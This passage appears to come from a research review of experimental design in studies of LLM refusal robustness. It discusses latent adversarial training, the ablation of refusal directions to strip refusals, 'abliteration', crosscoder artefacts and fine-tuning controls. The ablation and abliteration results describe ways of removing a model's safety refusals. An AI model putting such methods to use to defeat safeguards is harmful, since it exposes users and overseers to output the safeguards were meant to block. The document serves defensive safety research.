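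Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one fine-tuned with adversarial perturbations of its token vectors, and one fine-tuned with latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT adds the perturbation $\delta$ in the adversarial training formula to activations inside the network rather than to the input. In this study, it was added at the fourth layer.

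The team paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the model trained on perturbed token vectors. The team had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions instead.

Abbas's team then ablated refusal directions and measured how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. They tried each model's own direction and directions taken from the other models.

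| Model | Own direction | Original's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained on perturbed token vectors | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude from the first column that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own refusal direction than the other two models are to theirs. The gap between the LAT model and the original is only 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 assuming the two rates are independent, so it could be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the first column uses a different attack on each model, and the attack derived from the LAT model is the most effective.

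Under the most damaging direction tested on each model, the remaining refusal rates are instead 10.8% for the original, 13.7% for the model trained on perturbed token vectors and 16.9% for the LAT model. The LAT model now looks the most robust, although only its lead over the original is clearly larger than chance. The second model's 38.1% mostly reflects a weak attack, much as a failed search can make an image classifier look robust. The results support Abbas's finding that LAT produces a more effective direction, since the LAT direction did more damage than the alternatives in every model.

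The models share a starting point, so they don't differ in architecture or pretraining. But the original model had no extra fine-tuning, and the study has no version fine-tuned without an attack. The version with perturbed token vectors partly fills this gap. Refusal did not become more concentrated in that version, so extra fine-tuning does not always concentrate refusal. However, the team adapted the training settings to each defence, which could account for some of the difference between the fine-tuned versions.

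Two more copies would isolate the cause, one trained with the LAT recipe but a perturbation of zero, and the other with random perturbations of the same size at the same layer. Neither needs a search for harmful perturbations. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step search takes about two thirds of the computation in LAT for the text classifiers it studied. At that ratio, a control trained for the same number of steps as the LAT model would use about a third as much compute.

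Abbas's experiment tests only robustness to ablation, so it doesn't show which of the three models best withstands jailbreak prompts.

### Models from three developers

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) instead compares chat models from three developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. It studies a different kind of robustness, whether a model still defends settled science when the user expresses doubt. Cheon asked the models about climate change, vaccines and evolution in neutral and sceptical wordings.

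None of the models asserted the consensus on climate change noticeably less when a single message expressed doubt. Llama used almost three times as many phrases asserting it as before, Qwen used somewhat more, and Mistral used about the same number. Linear probes distinguished strongly sceptical prompts from neutral ones with 100% accuracy in Llama and Qwen but only 72% in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's responses stay steady only because the model largely fails to represent the user's scepticism.

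The comparison shows that three models can all hold their position yet differ internally, which a behavioural test alone would miss. It can't show that the difference in representation causes the difference in behaviour. The models have different pretraining data, architectures and fine-tuning, and anything that sets Mistral apart from the other two could explain the results equally well. This part of the study also includes no non-robust model, so it can't explain why some models retreat and others don't.

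The probe result has simpler explanations too. The confidence intervals match a sample of about 50 prompts per model, and a more flexible probe did worse than chance on Mistral, at 46%. The signal may be absent, or 50 prompts may be too few to find it. Over five turns of growing scepticism, Mistral began to assert the consensus more strongly, so it must pick up the scepticism at some point.

Cheon also replaced Llama's activations for sceptical prompts with those for neutral ones, which restored the neutral behaviour in half the items (p = 0.39). Cheon acknowledges that this result is inconclusive and rests the argument on the probes. To test the explanation for Mistral, one could fine-tune one copy of the model to detect scepticism and another, for equally long, on an unrelated distinction, then check whether only the first starts to respond to users' doubt.

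### Features that only look new

Even with the right earlier checkpoint, a comparison that uses a crosscoder can mark old features as new. A crosscoder is a single dictionary that researchers train on both models so they don't have to match features across separate SAEs. Each feature has one activation value but two directions, one for each model. If the direction for the earlier model has almost no length, the feature appears to exist only in the later model.

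Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in their work on crosscoders that the training penalty can produce this result by itself. The penalty keeps the number of active features low by charging for their strength in both models. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ in the pretrained model and $c$ in the chat model, and the crosscoder reconstructs these as $x$ and $y$. In the simplest case, it minimises

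$$(a-x)^2+(c-y)^2+\mu\,(x+y)$$

where $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. The best $x$ is $a-\mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu=1$, $a=0.4$ and $c=3$, the crosscoder sets $x=0$ and $y=2.5$. It has removed the feature from the pretrained model's side, although the pretrained model does have it.

The same penalty can also split a feature shared by both models into two, one for each model. The total penalty is $\mu(x+y)$ either way, so training does not favor the shared version. If the feature is split, the researcher would count one feature as lost and another as new.

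Minder's team checks for both errors by testing whether a supposedly new feature helps reconstruct the earlier model's activations. They also recommend crosscoders that limit how many features can be active at once, because a split feature then takes up two of the allowed places. Refusal in Gemma 2 9B can serve as a test because the answer is partly known. The pretrained version already refuses using the same direction as the chat version, so a crosscoder that marks every refusal feature as new has probably mistaken a shared feature for a new one.

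### Traces of the fine-tuning data

Two checkpoints can differ in ways unrelated to the defence. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues recorded a model's activations on the first few words of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, then subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones. When the fine-tuning data covered a narrow subject, the difference revealed that subject. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

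A defence that trains on a small set of harmful requests and refusals could leave such a trace. The defended model's activations would contain a direction related to weapons or apologies even on unrelated text, such as a recipe. A researcher might mistake this direction for a permanently active safety mechanism, when it only reflects the model's most recent training data.

A copy trained equally long on an equally narrow harmless subject, such as beekeeping, is a better control than one fine-tuned on varied harmless conversations, which would lack a narrow subject and so would not reveal the mistake. If the beekeeping copy has an equally strong direction for beekeeping, constant activity is not a sign of a safety mechanism. Another copy could be trained on news reports about crimes, which cover harmful topics without requests or refusals. Labunets's chemistry models provide refusals without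 harmful topics. Minder's team also found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, so the robust model and its controls should get the same proportion of ordinary text.

### When the earlier checkpoint is missing

If a developer has released only the final weights, outsiders can make their own pair by fine-tuning one copy with an additional defence and another without it, as in Elimadi's experiment with GPT-2. Comparing the two shows what the added defence does to an already defended model, but not what the developer's original safety training did.

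Another option is to remove refusal from the released model, either by ablation or by fine-tuning. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) made such a counterpart for each of ten models. The counterpart shares nearly everything with the original, but it is not equivalent to a model that never learned to refuse, because parts of the refusal mechanism may remain without affecting its answers. If ablation removed refusal, the two models also differ along the ablated direction by construction, so finding that difference is not a new result.

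If the question isn't about a particular product, researchers can use models released with controls. The same study describes six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from the Safety Pretraining project. The first was trained on unfiltered data and the second only on text rated safe. The next three add, one after another, rewritten versions of unsafe text, labels for harmful content and examples of refusals, and the last combines all the measures. Comparing neighbouring versions can show what a single ingredient adds, if the difference recurs in repeated pretraining runs.

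O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) released another matched set with *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering out text on biological threats. The filtered models resisted later fine-tuning meant to teach them this material. These models fail to give dangerous answers because they lack the knowledge, while a model that refuses may have it and withhold it. The set is therefore well suited to studying how models resist such fine-tuning, but much less suited to studying refusal.

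The most promising starting point for studying refusal is the set of models that Chang and colleagues released, which includes repeated pretraining runs. All of its fine-tuned models have had safety training, so it does not yet include non-robust models to pair them with, but the pretrained models and the fine-tuning recipe are public. In one experiment, the team replaced the safety examples with the same number from other safety datasets. Using harmless conversations as the replacements would give each model a non-robust partner from the same pretraining run, fine-tuned on the same number of examples. Six pairs, each from a different run, would be enough for the sign test.
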